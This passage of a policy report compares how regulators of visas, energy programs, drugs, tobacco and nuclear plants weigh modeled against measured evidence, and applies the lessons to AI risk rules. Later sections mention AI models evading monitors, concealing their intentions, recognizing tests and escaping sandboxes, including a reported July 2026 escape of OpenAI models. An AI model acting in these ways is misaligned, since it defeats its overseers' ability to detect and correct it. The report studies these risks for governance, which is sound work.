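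EB-5 also has a second check, which comes after an approved investor has had two years of conditional residence. The investor must then show that the money stayed invested and that the jobs were created. For payroll jobs, this directly tests the original forecast. For modeled jobs, USCIS can confirm that the developer spent the money and put up the building, but it still has to use a multiplier to estimate how many jobs resulted.

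### Deemed and metered energy savings

Energy-efficiency programs have a similar choice of evidence. A utility that subsidizes efficient refrigerators can claim "deemed" savings, a fixed amount per refrigerator, taken from a manual that its regulator has approved. Or it can claim metered savings, which an evaluator calculates from energy bills before and after the change, adjusting for factors such as weather. Deemed savings are cheap and predictable, but their accuracy depends on the studies behind the manual.

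Part of the saving depends on how people respond. Some customers, known as free riders, would have bought the efficient model without the subsidy. Others never claim the subsidy but buy one because the program made efficient models more common, which evaluators call spillover. A simple calculation of the savings that the program caused is:

net savings = N × s × r × (1 − f + g)

where N is the number of refrigerators, s is the deemed saving for each, r is the share of that saving that shows up on the meter, f is the share of free riders and g is the spillover. Suppose a utility subsidizes 1,000 refrigerators with a deemed saving of 100 kilowatt-hours a year each. It would claim 100,000 kilowatt-hours. If meters show only 60% of that, 30% of buyers are free riders and spillover adds 5%, the program really saved 45,000.

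The free-rider share is often the weakest input because evaluators may have to ask customers what they would have done without the subsidy. Customers may not know, or may give the answer they think the utility wants. A randomized trial avoids this problem because some people in the comparison group buy the efficient model on their own. The difference between the groups therefore already excludes free riders, and subtracting them again would understate the program's effect.

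### A randomized test of home weatherization

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) reports such a trial of the Weatherization Assistance Program, a federal scheme that pays for insulation and similar work in low-income homes. The program uses engineering software to predict how much energy each improvement will save, and chooses the work based on those predictions.

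The three economists randomly chose some eligible households in Michigan, encouraged them to apply to the program and helped them with the paperwork. The other households could still apply on their own. The economists used this design because they couldn't force anyone to take part, and they couldn't simply compare homes that had been through the program with homes that hadn't, since people who apply may differ from people who don't.

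With this design, the effect of weatherizing a home is the difference in average energy use between the two groups, divided by the difference in the share of homes weatherized. Suppose 8% of encouraged households get the work done, against 2% of the others, and the encouraged group uses 0.9% less energy on average. Assuming that encouragement affects energy use only by getting homes weatherized, the extra 6% of homes account for the whole difference, so they saved an average of about 15% each (0.9% / 0.06). Because few households take up the offer, the trial needs a large sample, and the researchers supplemented it with a non-randomized comparison.

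JLC's *Is Weatherization Worth It?* reports that weatherized homes used 10% to 20% less energy, which was only about 39% of the savings modelers had predicted. Fowlie and colleagues also found that the work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved.

An error of this size changes the decision. For every $1 of measured savings, the work cost about $2 and the software predicted about $2.50 in savings. Weatherization would have paid for itself if the prediction had been right, but the measured savings recovered only about half the cost. The ammonia-plant teams' estimates differed by much larger factors, yet all fell on the same side of their limit.

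One possible explanation for the shortfall in savings is the rebound effect, in which people whose homes are cheaper to heat turn up the thermostat. This indirect effect would be partly welcome, since residents would be warmer. But Fowlie and colleagues found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, so the projections were probably too optimistic. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect*, the researchers noted that engineering firms face no penalty when savings fall short, and that their tools do not use measured results. A model's errors can therefore persist for decades, even though meter readings could reveal them.

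Measured results also depend on the analysis. The 2015 paper put the annual return on the investment at about −9.5%, including wider benefits to society. The version published three years later put it at −7.8% and projected savings at more than three times actual savings, according to *The Costs Of The Weatherization Assistance Program Substantially Outweigh The Benefits* (2018). These changes are small compared with the gap between projected and measured results, and they don't affect the conclusion.

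That conclusion may not extend to other programs. Green Building Advisor's *Is Weatherization Cost-Effective?* reports that energy specialists complained that headline writers had not looked closely enough at the study. The study covered one program in one state, and evaluations of other home programs have mostly found smaller shortfalls. A regulator that applied a 39% discount to every efficiency program would probably understate the savings from some of them.

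### Biofuels and land on the other side of the world

Biofuel rules have to deal with indirect land-use change, an effect that makes biofuels look worse. When farmers sell corn to make ethanol, less is left for food and animal feed. Prices rise, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon from the soil and vegetation. In 2008, Searchinger and co-authors calculated that American corn ethanol went from modestly lower emissions than gasoline to much higher ones when this effect was included. Later models have mostly given smaller estimates of the effect, but they still differ severalfold.

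As a simplified example, suppose that using one hectare's corn for fuel instead of food would save 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if nobody cleared any land. Suppose also that clearing a hectare of forest releases 300 tonnes, which the modeler spreads over 30 years.

| Land cleared for each hectare used for fuel | Yearly emissions from clearing | Net effect of the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hectares | 1 tonne | Saves 1 tonne |
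| 0.2 hectares | 2 tonnes | No effect |
| 0.3 hectares | 3 tonnes | Adds 1 tonne |

The first column depends on how much prices rise, how much less people eat, how far farmers raise their yields and which land they clear. Satellites can show that somebody cleared a forest in Brazil, but not whether ethanol in Iowa was the reason. The result also depends on the modeler's choice to spread the emissions over 30 years. Over 20 years, clearing 0.2 hectares would add 3 tonnes a year and the fuel would do harm.

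Governments have responded to this uncertainty in different ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency must count significant indirect emissions when it decides which fuels qualify under the federal renewable fuel standard. California uses an approved model to add a fixed amount to the carbon score of each crop-based fuel. The EU instead limits how much fuel from food and feed crops can count toward its targets, and is phasing out support for the crops most associated with deforestation. In 2025, the US Congress excluded indirect land-use change from the emissions calculation for its clean-fuel tax credit. The same gallon of ethanol can therefore have a worse carbon score in California than under the federal tax credit.

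### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a credit for emissions that a project has prevented. A company can buy these credits to make up for its own emissions. The number of credits is the emissions expected without the project, called the baseline, minus the emissions that occur with it. The project's developer usually proposes the baseline using an approved method, and a private auditor checks it.

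Suppose a forest project's developers predict that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares without it, and loggers clear only 100. The project gets credit for saving 900. If similar forests without a project lost only 200 hectares each, the project saved about 100, or one-ninth of what was claimed. Some of the loggers may also have moved to another forest, so climate programmes usually deduct something for this "leakage".

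Evaluators can now make this comparison after the fact with satellite images and matched areas of forest. Researchers who pooled such studies across several types of project estimate that only a small minority of the credits they examined represented real reductions. The results vary a lot by project type. It is easier to verify that a factory destroyed an industrial gas than that a project kept trees from being cut down, though credits for destroying the gas can also encourage factory owners to produce more of it.

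### Caps, discounts, approved models, exclusion and later measurement

These programs handle a doubtful indirect effect in a handful of ways. Suppose a project has a direct benefit of 40 units, which everyone accepts, and its developer estimates an indirect benefit of 60. The credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Accept the result of an approved model | 100 |
| Cap indirect effects at half of the total credit | 80 |
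| Discount indirect effects by half | 70 |
| Exclude indirect effects | 40 |
| Measure the total effect later | Whatever the measurement finds |

If the indirect effect is 15 units, the project is worth 55, and the first three rules give it too much credit. If the effect is a harm of 50 units, the project is worth −10, and every rule except the last gives it positive credit even though it does net harm. Caps and discounts correct for exaggeration, but only if the developer is right about the direction of the effect.

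Leaving out an indirect effect is cautious only when the effect is a benefit. If USCIS doesn't count jobs from visitor spending, investors find it harder to qualify, but a tax credit that doesn't count emissions from land clearing is easier for fuel producers to claim.

Requiring an approved model makes claims comparable and stops applicants from choosing whichever model gives the most favourable estimate. But every estimate then contains the same model's errors, so the programme can't detect them by comparing claims. The Michigan trial shows how large such an error can be before anyone measures it.

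Later measurement is the only one of these methods that can reveal a mistake in the others, and it is also where the comparison with AI is weakest. Every house in the Michigan trial had a meter, and the program had weatherized homes for decades. Even so, the trial would almost certainly have been too small to show whether the work reduced deaths from house fires. A developer's claim that its published research makes an AI catastrophe less likely is even harder to test, because there are no catastrophes to count and the developer cannot observe what would have happened if it had published nothing.

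When outcomes are frequent, a regulator can also use past errors to correct new estimates. If metered savings are 60% of the prediction this year, 60% is a reasonable guess for similar homes next year. Nobody knows the equivalent percentage for a developer's claim that its example makes rivals more careful, so any discount on that claim would be arbitrary. Unlike home insulation, a software repair also faces attackers who look for ways around it, so it may reduce risk by less than estimated.

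Mistakes also do less harm in these programs. If a job estimate is wrong, the government has granted some visas for too little in return and can change the rule for the next applicants. The comparison works better for AI harms that are common and recoverable, such as fraud or minor break-ins, because a developer could count those with and without its intervention, much as the economists used meter readings in Michigan.

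## How drug, tobacco and nuclear regulators combine models with observation

Regulators of drugs, tobacco and nuclear power often have to decide whether something is safe enough before anyone can count the deaths it causes or prevents. So they accept estimates for some purposes, but limit what a company can do with them and usually require the company to collect better evidence afterwards.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

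A drug trial that counts deaths or strokes can take many years. Researchers can finish sooner if they measure something they expect will predict the outcome, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumor size for survival. Such a measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, medicine's version of a proxy measure.

A surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. Changing the surrogate must also change the outcome, and the treatment must not cause harm that the surrogate fails to reflect. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known demonstration of this.

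After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, and doctors treated these beats because they might lead to a fatal arrhythmia. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors gave this treatment for two decades without empirical evidence that it helped.

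The trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the main comparison. The 1,498 patients had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before the comparison began, the researchers had tried the drugs on the patients to check that they suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. (The trial also tested a third drug, moricizine.)

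The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. They were 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

A drug can improve the surrogate and still do harm. Suppose 4 in 100 patients would die without treatment, and extra beats cause half of those deaths. A drug that eliminates the beats should reduce deaths to 2 in 100. But if the drug itself triggers a fatal arrhythmia in another 8 patients, 10 in 100 die, which is 2.5 times as many as without treatment. In a trial that counted only extra beats, the drug would look completely successful. Extra beats may also be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case eliminating them would prevent few deaths even if the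 drug had no side effects.

Some surrogates remain useful despite this result. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, which doctors know because other trials counted strokes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also warns against overgeneralizing the trial's result, which doctors have applied to patients with heart conditions the trial did not include.

Training an AI model until a monitor flags fewer incidents could fail in a similar way, if the model learns to avoid the monitor.

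### Accelerated approval of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still lets companies sell some drugs based on their effect on a surrogate. It created this program, called accelerated approval, in 1992 after patient advocates asked for more flexibility. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* explains that the program covers drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. An early trial has to show a change in a surrogate that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, even if nobody has validated that surrogate. The company must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients benefit.

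Accelerated approval gets useful drugs to patients years earlier, but the confirmatory evidence is often weak or late. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* describes complaints that some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate endpoint, that companies finish the trials late, and that approvals can remain in place long after a trial has failed.

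Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) checked what had happened to 46 cancer approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug and one use:

| Outcome after more than five years | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had therefore converted some approvals without such evidence, often because the drug delayed tumor growth, another surrogate. Someone who took "converted to regular approval" to mean "shown to help patients" would overestimate how often the original surrogates were right.

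*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted from 1992 to 2022 and had converted to full approval by August 2024. Conversion was faster when the confirmatory trial found a large benefit, and slower when the drug had initially shown little benefit or raised safety concerns. The study concludes that patients and doctors should treat a delay as a warning sign. This makes sense, because a company can keep selling a doubtful drug until the trial is finished, so it has less reason to hurry than a company with a good drug.

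In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Recruiting for a trial is harder after approval, because patients who can already get the drug have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else. Congress also required companies to report on their progress about every six months and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. Most of the approvals with long track records predate these changes, so it is too early to say how much they have helped.

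### Two tests for safer tobacco

Tobacco companies used to sell "light" cigarettes, which produced less tar when a machine smoked them. People smoked them differently from the machine, taking deeper or more frequent puffs, and so lost much of the supposed benefit. Since 2009, a company has needed an order from the FDA before it can call a tobacco product less harmful, or even use words such as "light" or "mild". *Section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* provides for two kinds of order:

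| | Risk-modification order | Exposure-modification order |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may claim | The product causes less harm or disease | The product contains less of a substance, or exposes people to less of it |
| Effect on users | The product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm and disease | Exposure falls substantially, and later studies are "reasonably likely" to find less illness or death |
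| Effect on the population | It will benefit public health | The order is expected to benefit public health |
| When it is available | When the company has demonstrated both effects | When only long-term studies of disease could meet the stricter test |
| How long it lasts | A period that the FDA specifies | At most five years, unless the company applies again |

Both orders require the company to keep studying how people understand and use the product, and to send the results to the FDA every year. The FDA must withdraw an order if new evidence undermines it, if the company fails to do the required studies, or if changes in the comparison products mean the claim is no longer true.

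The population test requires the company to consider indirect effects, including harmful ones. Smokers who would otherwise have quit might switch to the new product instead, and people who have never used tobacco might start. Suppose a lifetime of smoking does 100 units of harm and a lifetime of using the new product does 40. Each smoker who switches completely avoids 60 units, and each new user who would otherwise have used nothing suffers 40. The product therefore improves public health as long as it attracts fewer than three new users for every two smokers who switch. But if the product actually does 80 units of harm, a smoker who switches avoids only 20, so four smokers must switch to offset the harm to one new user. In either case, people who use the product but keep smoking as much as before gain nothing.

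### General Snus and IQOS

The FDA has used both kinds of order. In October 2019, it issued risk-modification orders for eight General Snus products, which are moist tobacco held under the lip. The orders let the company say that using these products instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer and heart disease. According to FDA (2024), the evidence included long-term studies of disease in people who used the products. The FDA also found no sign that many young people were taking them up. It has since renewed the orders until November 2032, which it could do because the five-year limit applies only to exposure claims.

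IQOS, a device from Philip Morris that heats tobacco without burning it, had been on sale for only a few years and had no such record. The company applied for both kinds of order in 2016. In July 2020, the FDA refused to let it claim that switching from cigarettes reduces disease, but allowed a claim that switching completely reduces exposure to harmful chemicals. The FDA's *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application (MRTPA)* explains why.

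The evidence on exposure was strong. When smokers switched completely, signs of exposure to 15 harmful chemicals fell substantially. Of 108 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals tested, 107 were undetectable in the vapor or at lower levels than in cigarette smoke, but 80 other chemicals were at higher levels. The FDA still judged that the overall reduction in exposure was reasonably likely to mean less disease.

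The evidence on disease was much weaker. In two 90-day trials, the company looked for early biological signs of harm, but these were about the same in people who kept smoking, switched to IQOS or quit tobacco. Since quitting smoking reduces disease, the trials were evidently too short to detect a real reduction or measured the wrong things. They therefore provide little evidence for or against IQOS. A six-month trial found some differences, but the FDA couldn't tell whether they mattered for health.

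Customers may not distinguish a reduced-exposure claim from a reduced-risk claim. By law, an exposure claim must not mislead people into thinking that a product "has been demonstrated to be less harmful". The company's own tests found that people considered IQOS less risky than cigarettes, though still moderately risky. The FDA accepted this because it thought people were probably right, and it interpreted the law as forbidding claims that mislead them about how definite the evidence is. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comments to FDA on IQOS MRTP renewal* (2025) objected that independent research consistently finds that people take "reduced exposure" to mean "reduced risk". Readers could similarly mistake the block rate of an AI developer's filter for a measure of reduced risk.

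### A model of 90,000 avoided deaths

Philip Morris also modeled the effect of IQOS on the whole US population and predicted 70,000 to 90,000 fewer deaths over 20 years. The company assumed that 17% of smokers would be using IQOS within 10 years, 15% instead of cigarettes and 2% alongside them. It also assumed that nonsmokers would not be interested in IQOS.

The FDA found that the company had given no empirical evidence for its forecast of how many smokers would use IQOS, and very little justification for its assumption about nonsmokers. The agency cited e-cigarettes as an example of how hard it is to predict who will use a new product. It also thought 20 years was too short to capture the effects on young people who started using tobacco. It gave the projections little weight in its decision and relied instead on the chemical measurements, surveys of people's intentions and early data from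 other countries. It also required the company to monitor what happened next.

In September 2021, a US trade agency disrupted the monitoring by prohibiting the import and sale of IQOS for a reason unrelated to health. The product did not return until March 2025. FDA's *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)* (2026) reports that IQOS was on sale for only about 17 months of the four years that the orders covered. The company never ran its planned two-year study of IQOS users and smokers, and it completed only one round of an annual survey. When it updated its population model, it had to use public data instead of its own monitoring results.

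The limited data the company collected suggest that its model was optimistic. In the model, about 12% of IQOS users also smoked cigarettes (2 of the 17 points). In a survey of established users, 48.8% did, and only 35% used no other tobacco product. The comparison is rough because the model's figure was for the tenth year, while people in the survey had been using IQOS for about 11 months on average, and some may have stopped smoking later.

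Other results were more encouraging. Nearly 92% of the IQOS users had been smoking shortly before they started using IQOS, and about half of all users described themselves as former smokers by the time of the survey. The FDA compared this with a study in which about 7.5% of smokers had quit in the past year. But people who buy IQOS may already want to quit, and the survey included only those who had kept using it. A randomized trial would avoid both problems.

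In April 2026, the FDA renewed the exposure claim for five years, the maximum term. It had originally chosen four years because the product was so new. The law requires the FDA to withdraw an order if a company doesn't do the required studies, but this company could hardly study new users of a product it wasn't allowed to sell. The chemical evidence still supported the claim, and a product that is off the market can't do much harm. But the FDA granted a longer term without the evidence that the first term was supposed to produce. Its new order letter, one of the FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders*, again requires the company to study whether users switch completely, preferably by following the same people over time.

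### Nuclear regulation after the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators started out more confident in a model and later limited what they would use it for. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two US reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

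In 1978, a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study, and its criticism led the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to stop relying on the study's overall risk estimate. The panel considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more, but it found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The panel couldn't tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low.

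The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 gave some support to both of the panel's conclusions. It began with a fairly minor fault and became serious because operators misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, while regulators had paid more attention to the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study had helped find weaknesses even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

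The NRC now uses probabilistic assessment alongside its older deterministic rules, an approach it set out in a 1995 policy statement. The deterministic rules require, for example, that a plant be able to withstand certain accidents even if one piece of safety equipment fails, however low the modelled probability of that combination. Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic requirements in all five industries they compared, including aviation and finance. They argue that AI needs the same mixture, but that developers can't yet provide strong deterministic guarantees because they don't understand in enough detail how their models work.

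### How much a nuclear plant may change

Plant owners often ask the NRC for permission to change something, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how they can use a risk model to support the request. The engineers calculate core damage frequency with and without the change, and the NRC looks at the increase:

| Increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
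|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million per year | It will normally consider it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year | It will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year |
| More than 1 in 100,000 per year | It will not normally consider it |

There are similar limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could get away.

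Keeping the increase small isn't enough to get approval. The plant must still meet existing regulations (unless the owner is also asking for an exemption), keep several layers of protection and maintain adequate safety margins. The owner must also monitor the effect of the change. These requirements give some protection against accidents that the model leaves out. Under the guide, reviewers should also consider how uncertain the figures are and not treat the limits as exact.

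Ten changes that each add 9 in 10 million to the yearly frequency would each fall in the first row of the table, but together they would add 9 in a million, so the guide asks owners to track the cumulative effect. Because the limits are fixed numbers, an owner can't justify an increase with the marginal-risk argument that another plant has become more dangerous.

### Turning near misses into probabilities

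The Lewis panel also wanted the NRC to make more use of operating experience. In 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which calculates how close real events at nuclear plants came to damaging the core.

An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why this is worth doing. In September 1977, a valve stuck open and operators mistakenly reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake before it did serious damage. Eighteen months later, a very similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

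To analyze an event like this, the NRC takes what went wrong as given and uses a risk model to estimate the chance that everything else would have failed too. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The analysts might give the second generator a 5% chance of failing, which is higher than usual because whatever stopped the first one could affect both. If it failed, there might be a 10% chance that staff couldn't restore power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is then:

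0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The program can also analyze equipment that was broken but wasn't needed at the time. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 in 100,000 per year, but 9 in 100,000 per year while a certain pump is broken. If the pump was broken for three months, the added probability of core damage was a quarter of the difference, or 2 in 100,000.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the added probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Nobody had been hurt, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

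Precursors can provide much more information than a record of no accidents. Suppose 100 reactors have 10 precursors in a year, with an average probability of 1 in 10,000 of leading to an accident. Adding these up gives 0.001 expected accidents, or 1 per 100,000 reactor-years. If the only evidence were a year without accidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 per 100 reactor-years. The lower figure depends on the risk model, though, because the NRC has observed only the first part of each sequence and estimates the rest. The sum also leaves out accidents that would happen without any earlier warning.

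Analysts could apply the same method to the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. They would take the escape as given, list the protections that remained between the models and a disaster, and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed. The NRC can base such estimates on decades of tests of pumps and generators, but AI developers have very little comparable data. Staged escapes could provide some.

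### What each regulator lets an estimate do

| Program | What the company shows first | What this allows | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | A change in a surrogate endpoint | Selling the drug to patients with a serious disease | Trials of whether patients benefit |
| Exposure-modification order | Lower exposure to toxic substances | A claim about exposure but not about disease, for up to five years | Studies of how people use and understand the product |
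| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | A small modeled increase in core damage frequency | A change to a plant that already has a license | Monitoring of the effects of the change |

Accelerated approval gives the estimate the most influence, because without the estimate the company couldn't yet sell the drug for that use. Whether this is justified depends on who bears the risk. Patients with a serious disease may have few other options, and they can decide with their doctors whether to try an unproven drug and stop taking it if it doesn't work. Someone who might die in an AI-enabled attack can't choose whether to take that risk or end their exposure to it.

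An exposure-modification order changes only what a company can say about its product. The FDA had already allowed Philip Morris to sell IQOS without a reduced-exposure claim in 2019, after a separate review. The risk estimate also has a limited role under Regulatory Guide 1.174, because the plant has already met many other requirements. An AI developer could use a similar rule for updates to its models or safeguards, but it would first need a credible estimate of its total risk to compare with a fixed limit.

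These programs also differ in what happens if the company doesn't produce the later evidence. A drug with accelerated approval stays on sale unless the FDA or the company acts, so delay favors the company. An exposure-modification order expires, and the company must reapply and show that the product still meets the test. But expiry is effective only if the regulator is strict about renewals, and the FDA renewed the orders for IQOS even though the company had never run the most informative of its planned studies.

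## What AI laws and developers accept as evidence now

AI developers have much more freedom to choose their evidence than drug companies or nuclear operators do. By December 2026, the EU and California had binding laws that require developers of the most capable models to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law sets a minimum risk-reduction factor or a maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted their own procedures. On 30 November, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, each proposed further rules for the industry.

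| Instrument | Legal status | What the developer has to support | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, and the code is a voluntary way to comply | The model's large-scale risks are acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company has a published plan for catastrophic risks and follows it | State authorities |
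| OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews | Voluntary | The protections are sufficient for the next stage | Groups inside the company and a board committee |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Largely voluntary | The overall risk is low enough to go ahead | Mainly the company |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Safeguards are keeping up with capabilities | Government agencies or licensed testers |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Proposal | Safeguards are adequate at each threshold | Not yet specified |

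### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to address "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. Those that don't sign must meet the same legal duties in some other way.

For each systemic risk, a signatory to the code develops scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The code therefore requires modeled evidence, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Signatories don't have to count actual harm before release, which would be impossible for most catastrophes.

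OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian rules. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It sorts models into tiers defined by written descriptions of their abilities. In biology, for example, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and a Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's standard tests before release are proxies, and the company chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. It treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, and also uses expert attackers and outside evaluations. Its final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

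Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is cautious, but it's hard to say how much protection such a margin provides. Suppose a score of 60 on a test indicates a dangerous ability, and a company adds safeguards at 50. If scores rise by 15 points from one model to the next, a single release could take them from below 50 to above 60. Nobody knows how much risk the 10-point margin represents.

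The code leaves companies to decide what counts as an adequate justification. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model's abilities. When Astra refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and refuses 40. It scores 80% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 67% if the tester discards them. OpenAI's choice overstates the danger if anything, but another company could choose differently. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to list the points where such choices arise, so that companies have to disclose what they decided at each one.

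GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluations have also focused more on the standard public version of a model than on special versions for trusted users. This matters because a filter's block rate gives no information about users without the filter.

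Evidence from real use is supposed to supplement these estimates after release. Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office said data on how people use a model can feed into the assessment of systemic risk. The office also said that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

If new evidence seriously undermines a company's justification, the company has to update it. OpenAI says it records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. This is valuable if the conditions are specific. For example, the AI Office could test for itself whether a filter stops at least 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

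Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. It had sent requests for information by the end of that month, and in October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't imply that anyone broke the rules. Until the AI Office rejects a justification, companies won't know how much evidence it requires.

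The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for the evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Companies must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the roles should make it harder for a team that wants to release a model to approve its own estimate, although the company's management supervises all four roles.

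### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and can use modeled evidence, observed evidence or both.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the thinking behind the law. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to generate evidence for later policies, so that legislators don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late.

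SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and these reports may reveal that an earlier claim was wrong. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might claim that its filter cuts risk twentyfold because it blocks 95% of test attacks. If real attackers then got past the filter easily, the developer could defend the claim by producing its test results, even though those results never supported the twentyfold figure.

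Companies can also write one document to comply with the law and use another to make decisions. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework and an older Preparedness Framework, which it says covers cases where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic likewise wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary document may not have broken the law.

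SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law also provides for independent audits. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to check. If auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, they can confirm that it ran 10,000 test attacks and reported the block rate correctly, but the company still passes if the framework treats that block rate as a reduction in risk. An auditor who has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion could object to that, but would need a standard for how much evidence is enough.

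### OpenAI's safety reviews

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines that it hopes to develop into full safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines rely mostly on observation. Under them, developers should use partly trained models to attack the sealed environments they will train in, and should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds for blocking them.

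The guidelines also call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches a large share of misaligned actions. A month without detected incidents is stronger evidence when recall is higher.

OpenAI described its wider process in November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI groups these protections into four layers and relies on them to different degrees at each stage. During training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned (will behave as intended), it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gets broader access.

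OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts test the barrier directly, but the attackers are only as good as the models OpenAI already has. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, by the rule of three the success rate could still be 1%. The layers of protection may also share weaknesses. A model that conceals its intentions is harder to monitor and looks better aligned than it is, so OpenAI couldn't safely multiply the risk reductions from monitoring and alignment.

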